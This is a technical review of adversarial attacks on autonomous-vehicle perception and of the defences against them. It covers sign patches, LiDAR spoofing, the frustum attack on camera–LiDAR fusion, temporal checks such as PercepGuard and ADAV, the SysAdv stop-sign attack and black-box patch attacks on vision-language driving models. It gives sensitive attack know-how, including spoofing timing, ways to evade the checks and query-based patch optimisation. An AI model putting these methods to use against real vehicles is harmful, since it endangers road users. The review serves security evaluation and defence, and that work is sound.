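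Another, simpler problem is that the extra term is zero both when all the detectors miss the sign and when they all detect it with a confidence of 0.9. A strong penalty can therefore push the patch towards letting every detector find the sign, and the ASR against the base detector did fall when the penalty was large. The experiment rules out this particular term as an improvement, but it gives little evidence of how well the selection rule would withstand a loss that lowered every score together.

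An assessor can reasonably conclude that AdROD makes existing patches much less effective and is not trivial to defeat, but should not accept even 0.257 as the most an informed attacker could achieve.

### AdROD outdoors and on another vehicle

AdROD performed best in Wu and colleagues' own test on a private road, where the average ASR was 0.025 for AdROD-I and 0.058 for AdROD-II. In a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, a different camera recorded patched stop signs from a car travelling at 20 km/h. The camera's wide lens made the signs look smaller, so Wu and colleagues made two new patches, one optimised on low-resolution images and one on high-resolution images.

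| Test | Undefended | AdROD-I | AdROD-II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own outdoor test | 0.46–1.00 within 12 metres | 0.025 | 0.058 |
| Third-party vehicle, low-resolution patch | 0.719 | 0.219 | 0.344 |
| Third-party vehicle, high-resolution patch | 0.759 | 0.310 | 0.345 |

AdROD-I's attack success rate (ASR) was nine to twelve times higher on the third-party recordings than in the outdoor test. Part of the gap arises because the outdoor averages include distances beyond 12 metres, where the patch had no effect even on the undefended detector. Averaging can't explain most of the gap, though, because the undefended ASRs were broadly similar in the two tests.

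The third-party samples also seem to be very small. Rates of 0.219 and 0.310 match 7 of 32 and 9 of 29 frames. With 29 independent frames, a 95% interval around 0.310 would run from about 0.17 to 0.49, which is still well above 0.025, although frames from one drive are not independent. Most likely, the defence's performance depends on the camera and the apparent size of the sign, so a developer can't assume that a result from one camera will hold for another.

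The third party supplied only the recordings. Wu and colleagues had optimised the patches without taking AdROD into account, and they ran AdROD on the recordings afterwards. The higher ASRs therefore come from a change of camera and patch, not from an adaptive attack. An adaptive patch on that vehicle could raise the ASR further.

In a driving simulation with a similar patch, neither mode missed a stop at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, AdROD-I still missed none and AdROD-II rarely missed one. AdROD-I runs at only 5.4 frames per second on the team's embedded computer, but it missed no stops in the simulation even when the team slowed perception to 5 frames per second. AdROD-II is much faster, at 68.7 frames per second without an attack and 13.9 on average during one. However, it can detect that a sign has vanished only after detecting the sign at least once. If a patch works from the moment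 the sign comes into view, AdROD-II never generates its extra detectors. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest running the full set of detectors at regular intervals as a fallback.

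## Defences that compare sensors or frames, and attacks built against them

AdROD-II starts its extra detectors when a tracked sign vanishes, so it uses earlier frames to check the current one. Other defences also check a detection against evidence from outside a single camera image, such as the geometry of a LiDAR scan, a second sensor or an object's past movement. An attacker must both fool the detector and make the result agree with this evidence. This is harder when the attacker controls less of the evidence.

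### How an attacker puts false points into a LiDAR scan

A LiDAR sensor measures the time $t$ between sending a laser pulse and receiving its reflection, and computes the distance as $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. A spoofer sends false reflections by detecting the LiDAR's pulses with a photodiode and firing its own laser back after a chosen delay. Each extra 100 nanoseconds of delay moves the false point 15 metres further away.

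A spoofer that fires only after it receives a LiDAR pulse can't make a point appear closer to the LiDAR than the spoofer is. To make a point appear closer, it has to predict the next pulse and fire early, a technique known as synchronised spoofing.

Adding false points to a LiDAR scan does not always make a driving system detect a false car. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), replaying recorded spoofing signals to Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, never made it report an obstacle. Optimising the points' positions raised the success rate to about 75%, and as few as 60 points could be enough.

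*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) examines why 60 points could pass for a car 5 to 8 metres ahead, when a real car there returns about 2,000. Real cars also return few points when they are far away or partly hidden. The team moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones from KITTI to just in front of the vehicle, and three detectors detected all 200 as cars. The detectors had evidently not learned that a nearby car in full view can't return so few points.

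Sun and colleagues built an attack that needs no knowledge of the detector. It copies the LiDAR points of a partly hidden car into the empty road ahead. With more than 60 points, it succeeded over 80% of the time on all three detectors. They capped the attacker at 200 points, the most their spoofer could reliably inject into a Velodyne VLP-16, a common research LiDAR. Adding fake cars to the training data barely helped. On PointPillars, it lowered the attack success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% and made the detector much worse at finding real cars that were hard to see.

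### Occlusion checks: CARLO and SVF

A solid car blocks laser beams, so it returns many points when near and leaves a shadow behind it where the LiDAR records almost nothing. A sparse fake car lets most beams through, and Sun and colleagues built two defences on this difference.

CARLO checks each box after detection. It looks at the frustum, the pyramid of space that starts at the sensor and widens to enclose the box, and computes

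$$g = \frac{\text{points behind the box}}{\text{all points in the frustum}}$$

If a real car returns 2,000 points and 50 more lie behind it, $g$ is 50/2,050, or 0.02. If a fake car has 60 points and 1,900 beams pass through it to the background, $g$ is 1,900/1,960, or 0.97. For unclear cases, CARLO runs a slower check that divides the box into small cells and calculates the share that beams crossed without hitting anything.

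Sequential view fusion (SVF) builds the check into the detector. It arranges the points from the LiDAR's viewpoint, where fake points appear scattered among background points that a real vehicle would have blocked. A network scores how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and the detector receives these scores along with the points.

CARLO reduced the mean attack success rate from about 80% to 5.5%, and SVF reduced it to 2.3%. Sun and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. They attacked CARLO by looking for a pattern that would produce a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. They attacked SVF by trying to raise the points' vehicle scores, but the average stayed below 0.2, compared with 0.73 for real vehicles.

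Both attacks could only rotate a ready-made pattern around the sensor and change its distance, which amounts to choosing two numbers, although the threat model let the attacker control up to 200 points. Sun and colleagues explain CARLO's result by noting that moving the whole pattern hardly changes the size of the box. That is a limit of the attack they chose, so the result is weak evidence about CARLO itself. The attacker also tried only to make a fake car appear on open road a few metres ahead.

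### The frustum attack

Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, changed where the false points go. They first ran the earlier attack on four detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data. On three, the attack success rate was generally below 5%, because the camera showed nothing where the LiDAR data indicated a car. The fourth, EPNET, remained vulnerable, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

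A single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance, so a car in the image could be anywhere along its frustum. The frustum attack puts false LiDAR points inside the frustum of a real car, some metres in front of or behind it. The camera detects a car and the LiDAR detects a cluster of points in the same direction, so their outputs are consistent.

In one example, Hallyburton and colleagues scattered 20 random points 7 metres behind a car that had 238 real points. The fusion detector Frustum PointNet reported a car at the false position and no longer detected the real one. CARLO's ratio, $g$, doesn't reveal the fake car, because the real car blocks most of the beams that would have passed through the fake one. If 10 points lay behind the fake car, $g$ would be only 10/268, or 0.04.

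Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt the defences because the original developers had released no code. The rebuilt CARLO and SVF performed as originally reported against the earlier attack, so the rebuilds seem fair. Of the frustum attacks that fooled the undefended detector, 92.3% to 100% still succeeded against CARLO and 90.3% against SVF. ShadowCatcher, which looks for abnormal shadows, stopped more of them, but on the four fusion detectors it still missed 57.8% to 90.5% and also rejected 64.4% to 96.9% of real objects.

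This attack is adaptive solely because the attacker understands what the checks compare, and it needs no gradient. The attacker stays within the same 200-point limit, knows nothing about the detector and needs only the rough position of one real car.

CARLO also made a new attack possible. An attacker can place false points behind a real car so that beams appear to pass through it, and CARLO then discards the car. This worked more than 40% of the time on cars 50 metres away.

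To get the headline result, the team tried many combinations of point count and distance on each car in the KITTI validation data, and counted the car as attackable if any combination created a false object. Between 15 and 40 metres, nearly 100% of cars were attackable on all seven detectors. About half of the cars at 35 metres could also be hidden, except with EPNET. These figures are enough to refute a robustness claim, but they overstate an attacker's chances on the road, where nobody can try hundreds of combinations on the same scene and keep the best.

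A tracker made the attack harder but did not stop it. Hallyburton and colleagues tested the attack against a Kalman filter that rejects any detection too far from its prediction, moving the false points a little at a time. The filter accepted eight of ten false detections over two seconds, enough to create a false car on a collision course. On data recorded in a simulator, Apollo responded to a frustum attack with emergency braking. With real hardware, the team could move the false points at will, but only while the spoofer and the victim's LiDAR were stationary.

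*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion* cites earlier work that optimised the shape and texture of a physical object until both the camera and the LiDAR missed it. That attack needed white-box access or a very close substitute model. Fusion can also fail if the two sensors' data come from different moments, a weakness studied in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*.

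### What newer LiDARs change

Nearly all of this work used the VLP-16 LiDAR. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) measured spoofing on nine LiDARs and found that earlier tests had overestimated attackers' abilities in some ways and underestimated them in others.

Earlier studies assumed an attacker could inject any precomputed pattern of points. Nobody had demonstrated this convincingly, and it proved feasible only on the VLP-16. Many newer LiDARs fire at slightly random times, so a spoofer can't predict the next pulse. Some also give their pulses a fingerprint and check the reflections for it. These features defeat synchronised spoofing, including the best earlier method for removing objects.

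But the 200-point limit was far too low. With better optics and electronics, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points into a scan and could place a fake object close ahead of the vehicle without exploiting any weakness in the detector. A spoofer this strong could in principle give a fake car as many points as a real one, with few beams passing through it. CARLO's and SVF's results at 200 points may therefore not hold against it.

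The newer security features also protected less than expected. Sato and colleagues found an attack that doesn't need to predict when the LiDAR will fire. It sends pulses much faster than the LiDAR does, so that false reflections drown out the real ones. It can remove more than 5,000 points from an area of 10 by 10 metres, enough to cover about five cars. An earlier attack without synchronisation had hidden only a metal plate about 40 centimetres wide, for less than four seconds.

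*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes hiding real objects as more dangerous than creating false ones, because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision. CARLO can't defend against this, since it can only reject boxes that the detector has already produced. Comparing the LiDAR data with the camera could reveal the error, but it wouldn't restore the missing points. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), the false points look statistically the same as real ones in the finished point cloud. It proposes a defence that uses the full waveform, the light signal that the sensor records before reducing it to points.

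It is less clear how well the frustum attack works on newer LiDARs. Hallyburton and colleagues showed that the false points needn't form the outline of a car, but their random clusters still varied in distance by only about 10 centimetres, which requires precise timing. A spoofer mounted on the target car might achieve this without predicting the LiDAR's pulses. It could answer each pulse after a fixed delay, which would place the false points behind the spoofer in the same direction from the LiDAR. This needs testing on the newer sensors.

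### Newer LiDAR detectors are no harder to fool

A second sensor helps less if its own detector is easy to fool. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) reports results for five published attacks on two older and two newer detectors, without fusion or added defences. The table shows what percentage of its AP for cars each detector lost on nuScenes.

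| Detector | Clean mAP, all classes | Points added | Points shifted | Points deleted | Internal features attacked | LiDAttack (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (older) | 35.9 | 85.4 | 10.0 | 25.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint (older) | 58.0 | 3.9 | 65.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 | −0.1 |
| PillarNeSt (newer) | 66.9 | 32.2 | 20.2 | 24.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| FocalFormer3D (newer) | 70.5 | 7.8 | 38.9 | 20.6 | 17.5 | 0.3 |

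Standard attacks can rank the same detectors in opposite orders. Of the four detectors, CenterPoint appeared the most robust in tests that only added points and the least robust in tests that only shifted them. PointPillars and PillarNeSt divide the scene into vertical columns, which reduces the effect of small shifts but lets a few added points change a whole column.

Chandorkar and colleagues tested only one black-box attack, so the last column doesn't support their broad conclusion that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. Sun and colleagues fooled PointPillars more than 80% of the time without any knowledge of the model, although they were trying to make it detect a car that wasn't there, not to hide a real one. *LiDAttack* (2024) reports misleading detectors in physical tests by placing a printed object beside the target. The white-box attacks edited stored scans, so their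 results don't show that a roadside laser could make the same changes.

### Does the object move like its label?

PercepGuard checks a camera detector's output over several frames. As Man, Muller and colleagues explain in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, a person's bounding box is usually tall and narrow and stays near the edge of the image, while a car's is wider and moves differently. PercepGuard uses a recurrent neural network to predict an object's class from its sequence of boxes alone, and raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the detector's label.

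In the evaluation of PercepGuard, all attackers had white-box knowledge of the detector, and adaptive attackers also had it of PercepGuard. PercepGuard caught 99% of patches designed without regard to it and 85.6% of adaptive patches, with false alarms on at most 5% of clean tracks. To make a car pass as a "person", an adaptive patch had to change the label and also make the bounding boxes tall and narrow.

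Man and colleagues then gave the network the camera vehicle's speed and the object's speed relative to it. With these inputs, a tall bounding box is no longer enough to pass an object off as a pedestrian, because a pedestrian can't keep pace with a car at motorway speed. Detection of adaptive attacks rose to 99% on simulated driving data. In physical tests with screens and projectors, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, though with so few trials the true miss rate could be as high as 15%.

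PercepGuard has performed worse in other teams' tests. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) built 147 sequences in which a patch made a car look like a pedestrian, and PercepGuard's F1 score, which is lowered by both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.781. The original detection rate of 99% and false alarm rate of 5% would give an F1 score of about 0.97 on an equal mix of clean and attacked tracks.

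Two later attacks evaded PercepGuard almost completely. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifted an object's bounding boxes slightly so that the vehicle predicted the wrong path for it. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes, because a car that has moved slightly still looks and moves like a car. The original claim for PercepGuard covers only false labels, so this result doesn't refute it. *FlyTrap* (2025) attacked cameras that follow a chosen object, using an attack designed to stay consistent over time. PercepGuard detected 2.8% of these attacks, which is below its usual false alarm rate. The test used boxes from the last ten frames and no speed data, so it did not cover the stronger version of PercepGuard.

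*VOGUES* tracks an object's parts, such as a person's pose, so the attacker has to match more detail. It reports detecting 96.78% of attacks. Adaptive attacks needed perturbations 30 times stronger than earlier attacks did, though a better attack might succeed with weaker ones.

### Did anything vanish since the last half-second?

PercepGuard needs a bounding box to check, so it can't help when a patch makes the detector miss an object. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (Mu, 2024) presents ADAV, which compares the detector's raw output with its output half a second earlier. If the mean squared difference exceeds a threshold, ADAV uses the gradient to find the pixels most responsible for the change, covers them and runs the detector again.

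Mu pasted moving patches into 100 driving videos. The patches reduced the undefended detector's mAP from 0.46 to 0.22, and the ADAV defence restored it to 0.36. Local Gradient Smoothing restored it to 0.30 and harmed detection on clean video more than ADAV did. ADAV flagged 95% of frames with a large patch and 52% of frames with a small one.

The patches came from an attack on the detector alone, so this was not an adaptive test. ADAV also assumes that the first half-second of video is clean, then stores every output it accepts as a reference for later frames. An attacker could exploit this by making objects fade gradually.

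The published averages allow a rough estimate of how well that might work. The difference was 25.5 between clean frames and 46.9 when a patch appeared, so the patch added 21.4. Because the measure is squared, a change spread over four equal steps adds only a sixteenth as much at each step, or about 1.3. This assumes that the patch's effect is independent of ordinary changes in the scene. Clean frames already vary by more than that (standard deviation 6.2), so the threshold would rarely catch it. Simply driving towards a sign with a patch on it might produce such a slow change, because the patch grows larger in the image.

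*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) predicts where LiDAR objects should be from their motion and reports detecting 98% of fake cars. The frustum attack is harder to detect this way because its points move gradually, which makes their motion plausible. *AD²* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise disagreement between overlapping cameras and between successive frames. Because the classifier learns from labelled examples, it would also need testing against attacks unlike those in its training data.

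### When the extra evidence constrains the attacker

The defences gave their attackers very different amounts of knowledge, and each one leaves an informed attacker with several conditions to meet together.

| Defence | Attacker in the main tests | What an adaptive attacker must achieve together |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Knew the defence, but could only rotate and shift a ready-made pattern | A false car that the detector accepts and that few beams appear to cross |
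| SVF | Same limits | A false car that convinces both the point-scoring network and the detector |
| Camera–LiDAR fusion | Knew only roughly where a real car was | False points in the direction of something the camera also detects |
| PercepGuard | Knew the detector and, in adaptive tests, the defence | A false label with boxes that fit it and, in the stronger version, a fitting speed |
| ADAV | Knew the detector only | Missing objects, with either a slow change between frames or no obvious cluster of suspicious pixels |

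With most fusion detectors, an attacker can no longer fake a car on an empty road with a few dozen lidar points, and has to find a real car and line up the laser with it. But restricting the choice of attacks doesn't guarantee a lower worst case. On fusion detectors, the attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% when the attacker ignored the camera, but nearly every car at middle distances was vulnerable when the attacker took it into account.

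The checks constrain an attacker most when they use a quantity that the attack can't change. A patch on the car ahead can change the detector's output, and therefore the shape of the box, but not the car's speed, which is probably why adding speed helped PercepGuard so much. Similarly, a second camera in a different position could measure the distance that the frustum attack exploits. LIFE, an existing defence, uses stereo cameras, but Hallyburton and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that LIFE would miss the attack because it checks the distance of only a few points and otherwise compares flat projections.

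A laser also cannot interfere with inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's acceleration and rotation. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) used LiDAR spoofing to make a vehicle misjudge its position, then detected the attack by comparing the LiDAR's estimate of movement with the inertial one. To avoid detection, an attacker who knows about this check must keep each false movement small enough to pass as inertial error. A slow attack might still succeed because inertial estimates drift over time.

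## From detector errors to what the vehicle does

An attack that gets past every check still has to change how the vehicle moves. Most of the attack success rates (ASRs) given so far measure the share of frames or images in which a detector made a mistake, but a car can drive safely despite many such mistakes. The outcome depends on when the mistakes happen, how fast the car is going and what the software does between detection and braking.

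### A stop-sign approach in numbers

Take a car that approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, with a camera that records 20 frames per second. It moves 0.67 metres between frames. The distance it needs to stop is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, use 6.0 m/s² for the hardest braking and 3.4 m/s² for safe braking, which gives these distances:

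| Speed | Travel per frame | Stopping distance, hardest braking | Stopping distance, safe braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0.56 m | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 0.67 m | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 0.78 m | 20 m | 36 m |

One tracker setting in the same paper starts a track after four consecutive detections and deletes it after six consecutive misses. If the sign first becomes detectable at 45 metres, the camera records about 45 frames before the car reaches the 15-metre point, where it must brake hard to avoid crossing the line.

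Suppose a patch hides the sign in 38 of those 45 frames, an ASR of 84%. At that ASR, whether the car stops can depend on when the seven detections occur. If they come in the last seven frames, the tracker picks up the sign at about 17 metres and the car can still stop. If they are scattered singly along the approach, the tracker never starts a track and the car drives through.

Once a track exists, the attacker needs the detector to miss the object in six consecutive frames to remove it, which takes 0.3 seconds and 4 metres of road. If each frame had an independent 90% chance of a miss, the detector would miss the object in all six given frames 53% of the time. With a 50% chance per frame, this would happen 1.6% of the time. Another setting in the paper removes a track only after 40 consecutive misses, or 27 metres at this speed. Even with a 90% chance per frame, a given run of 40 frames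 would all be misses only 1.5% of the time.

### Earlier attacks and SysAdv

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks make a car run the sign. They printed signs with three attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) and filmed them outdoors along a driving line from 45 metres to 4 metres. They measured how often a detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then, in a driving simulator, they randomly deleted sign detections to match the measured rates and passed the rest to a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu Apollo and standard controllers.

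The attacks had average success rates of 5.2% to 71.2% against four detectors. None caused a violation at 25 to 35 mph in settings where the car stopped for a clean sign.

The highest of these averages, for RP2 on the YOLOv2 detector, is weak evidence that the patch works. YOLOv2 could not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres, and the average counts every miss at those distances as a successful attack. By the same calculation, a clean sign would have an "attack success rate" of 66%. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

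SysAdv, the attack that Wang and colleagues built in response, makes two changes to the averaging over views of the sign. Earlier attackers had sampled sign sizes uniformly, but a car at constant speed sees a small sign for most of the approach. A sign of width $L$ at distance $D$ appears $s = fL/D$ pixels wide, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If the approach starts at distance $D_0$ and the camera records $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size $s$ is

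$$F(s) = \frac{\eta}{v}\left(D_0 - \frac{fL}{s}\right), \qquad \frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{\eta f L}{v s^2}$$

SysAdv therefore samples each size with probability proportional to $1/s^2$, so a 100-pixel sign gets a quarter of the weight of a 50-pixel one.

The other change limits the range of sign sizes. SysAdv ignores distances shorter than the stopping distance, where a detection comes too late for the vehicle to stop in time, and distances at which the detector rarely detects even a clean sign. The narrower range also makes the optimisation easier. In simulation, an RP2 patch made for signs of 30 to 100 pixels had an average ASR of 70.5%, compared with 51.9% for one made for 30 to 416 pixels.

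The table gives the share of ten simulated runs in which the car crossed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Size weighting only | Range limit only | Both (SysAdv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
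| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

On YOLOv5, SysAdv raised FTE's overall ASR only to 62.3%, below the original RP2's 71.2%, but at 35 mph the car ran the sign every time. At that speed it needs 20 metres to stop, and the patch hid the sign in about 98% of frames between 20 and 35 metres. At 25 mph, the car can wait to brake until it is 10 metres away. The patch hid the sign in only 4% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, and even the 10% in the table required adding a smoothness penalty to the loss.

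The zeros in the "Original" column depend on the settings. When Wang and colleagues tried three tracker settings and two braking rates at 35 mph, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 18% of runs on average, and SysAdv in 98%. Earlier attacks also had more effect when the target was a pedestrian. A published adversarial T-shirt led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and SysAdv's changes raised this to 82%.

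Deleting detections at random treats each frame as independent. Real misses probably cluster, because the light and viewing angle change slowly as a car approaches. Clustering makes long runs of both misses and detections more likely, so the simulation could be wrong in either direction.

### Tests on commercial cars

Many production cars have traffic-sign recognition, which shows the current speed limit or a stop sign on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study with the same lead author, tested the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks on four 2023 or 2024 model-year cars from popular brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they optimised each patch against YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN and hoped it would also work on the cars. They drove each car towards the patched signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking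 structure and watched the display.

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign and car never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers. The two exceptions, one RP2 patch and one SIB patch, hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. FTE had the best transfer rate in its own paper, 89.8%, but failed on every car.

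This may be partly because some cars store signs by location. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed or cleared the sign at the right place, whereas an ordinary tracker keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most. In a car that stores signs, detecting the sign for one second is enough to defeat a hiding attack, even if the patch hides the sign for the rest of the approach.

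To estimate the effect, Wang, Xie and colleagues divide the approach into $n$ distance ranges with frame-level ASRs $f_1, \ldots, f_n$ and compute

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (f_i)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance at which the detector first detects a clean sign, $v$ is the speed and $t$ is the time the software needs to store a sign. The ratio $d/vt$ is the number of chances to store the sign, and the attack must succeed every time. The formula uses the share of hidden frames in a stretch as the probability of hiding the sign throughout it, which is a rough approximation.

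| Hiding attack, white-box | Average frame-level ASR | SysHA |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

If a vehicle stores the signs it detects, an attacker who wants it to report a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once during the approach. By the corresponding formula, SIB's false stop sign succeeded 87.6% of the time with white-box access and 64.2% when transferred to other models, compared with 45.1% and 12.4% for its hiding attack. The hiding attack had the higher frame-level ASR.

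However, whether a car stored signs does not explain which cars resisted the patches. All six patches failed on one car that did not store signs, while the car that the attackers fooled did store them. Many patches probably failed to transfer to the cars' detectors.

The low driving speed in the tests may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road. If a patch has an ASR of 90% at every distance, the sign is visible from 30 metres and the car needs one second to store it, the formula gives 79% at 30 mph but only 24% at 5 mph, because the slower car has six times as many chances to store the sign. Three runs per combination is also very few, since an attack with a true success rate of 63% would fail all three about 5% of the time.

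The older *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports more success. Its printed signs, also made without access to the car's software, consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions. Both studies fit the view that some production systems are vulnerable to transferred patches, but that most published patches don't work on most cars.

### Driving agents in CARLA

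Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked complete driving agents, which steer the car rather than only display signs on a dashboard. They ran the attacks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on three agents from a public competition (TCP, NEAT and Rails) and left the agents' code unchanged. The attacker had the weights of the neural network that processes the camera images but did not know the rest of the agent.

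Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. A patch of random noise and a patch optimised without correcting for how colours look in the simulator both had no effect on TCP. The team had to switch off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, so a printed version might perform worse.

Patches designed to steer the car out of its lane fooled the networks in TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both networks predict a path of waypoints, and a feedback controller converts the path into steering. If the path points too far from the next GPS target, a rule replaces it with the direction of that target. Even when Wong and colleagues overwrote the predicted direction with a constant left turn, the cars did not leave their lanes. When they disabled TCP's rule, the patch succeeded. They calculate that GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at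 least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

These patches were not designed to evade the rules. An attacker who knew the rules could look for a place where the false path and the GPS target lie in similar directions, or keep the deviation just under the rule's limit. The experiment shows that the rules stop an attack aimed only at the network, but not how well they would work against an adaptive one.

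### Distance errors in OpenPilot

OpenPilot is open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai. Its main network, Supercombo, estimates the distance to the car ahead. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the part of recorded driving videos that shows that car. The table gives the average error in metres under Auto-PGD, one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack. A positive error means the network overestimates the distance.

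| Defence | Car within 20 m | Car at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 | −21.25 |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 |

An error of 34 metres could make a car accelerate towards stopped traffic. But a recorded video doesn't change when the car brakes, so the experiment can't show whether the car would crash. Some defences bring new risks, since a distance estimate that is 21 metres too short could cause needless braking on a motorway. The diffusion model takes one to two seconds per image, which is far too long for a moving car.

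The comparison appears to use attacks that were not designed around the defences, so the low errors in the first column are no evidence that the defences would work against an adaptive attacker. The paper's stop-sign tests also raise doubts about attack strength, because random noise lowered YOLOv8's mAP to 70.49% while Auto-PGD left it at 95.09%. Auto-PGD is an optimised attack and should do more harm than noise, so something probably went wrong when it was run.

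### Driving systems built on vision-language models

Some newer research systems replace the chain of detector, tracker and planner with a vision-language model (VLM), which takes in camera images and answers in text, such as a recommendation to brake. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three such systems, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. In one scene, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, a patch on a billboard was meant to make the car turn right into a concrete barrier.

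The attacker could see only the models' answers. At each step, the attack made 20 random changes to the patch, tried each change and its opposite, and measured how close the model's answer was in meaning to a target sentence such as "The driver should turn right to exit the highway". It then moved the patch in the direction that had worked best. Over 150 steps this takes 6,000 queries, or 30,000 if the five random views of each changed patch count separately.

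The models recommended the attacker's action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack. The longest run of failures in a trial averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames. The frames were sampled half a second apart, so the models were wrong for about three seconds or more. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that requiring agreement over three to five frames would not help. But they did not test such a filter, and a car camera running at 20 frames per second would record nine more images between each sampled pair.

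Under attack, LeapVAD sometimes mentioned the pedestrian but still recommended the unsafe action. Its descriptions included a pedestrian-related word in 48.2% of frames, and it recommended the unsafe action in 68.4%, so both happened in at least 16.6% of frames. Some of that overlap may come from the keyword search, which would also count a phrase like "no pedestrian ahead".

Fernandez and colleagues report the actions the model recommends but no collision rate. As with TCP and NEAT, a rule or emergency brake outside the model could overrule a bad recommendation, so these figures are frame-level attack success rates for a new type of model.

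### Do white-box tests exaggerate the danger?

The low success rate on commercial cars supports an objection to white-box adaptive testing. Real attackers usually lack the model's weights, and they have to print their patches and leave them outdoors. On this view, a developer can learn little about the threat on the road from an ASR obtained with full access.

The weaker part of the objection concerns printing. Printing makes many patches less effective, as the photographs in *APRICOT* showed, but an attacker who plans for it can overcome much of the loss. When Wang, Luo and colleagues tested SysAdv on printed signs outdoors, its FTE patch still hid the sign from YOLOv5 in at least 93% of frames beyond 20 metres. In AdROD's tests, a printed patch could also hide a sign completely from an undefended detector at some distances.

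Lacking the detector's weights is a bigger obstacle, but patches do transfer between research models. Cao and colleagues optimised patches on a single detector. By their strict measure of a hidden pedestrian, the patches reached success rates of up to 52% on other detectors. However, they counted an image as a success if at least one pedestrian in it was hidden, which makes success easier in crowded scenes.

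Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised patches on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. The patches lowered the mAP of SSD, a detector not used in the optimisation, to 32.08% on COCO photographs, compared with 56.89% for a plain grey patch. This 25-point loss lies between the 35 points lost on YOLOv5 and the 18 lost on Faster R-CNN. They show photographs of printed patches working but give no success rates for them.

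Anyone can download OpenPilot's network, so attackers can target it directly instead of relying on transfer from another model. A manufacturer that builds on a public model gives attackers a close substitute for its own. To get the same access to a closed system, an attacker would have to extract the weights or reconstruct the design. Wang, Xie and colleagues say there is no effective general way to do this for commercial sign recognition, and Wong and colleagues mention extracting an agent's code or configuration only as future work. The case that extraction is a practical threat to cars is therefore weak at present.

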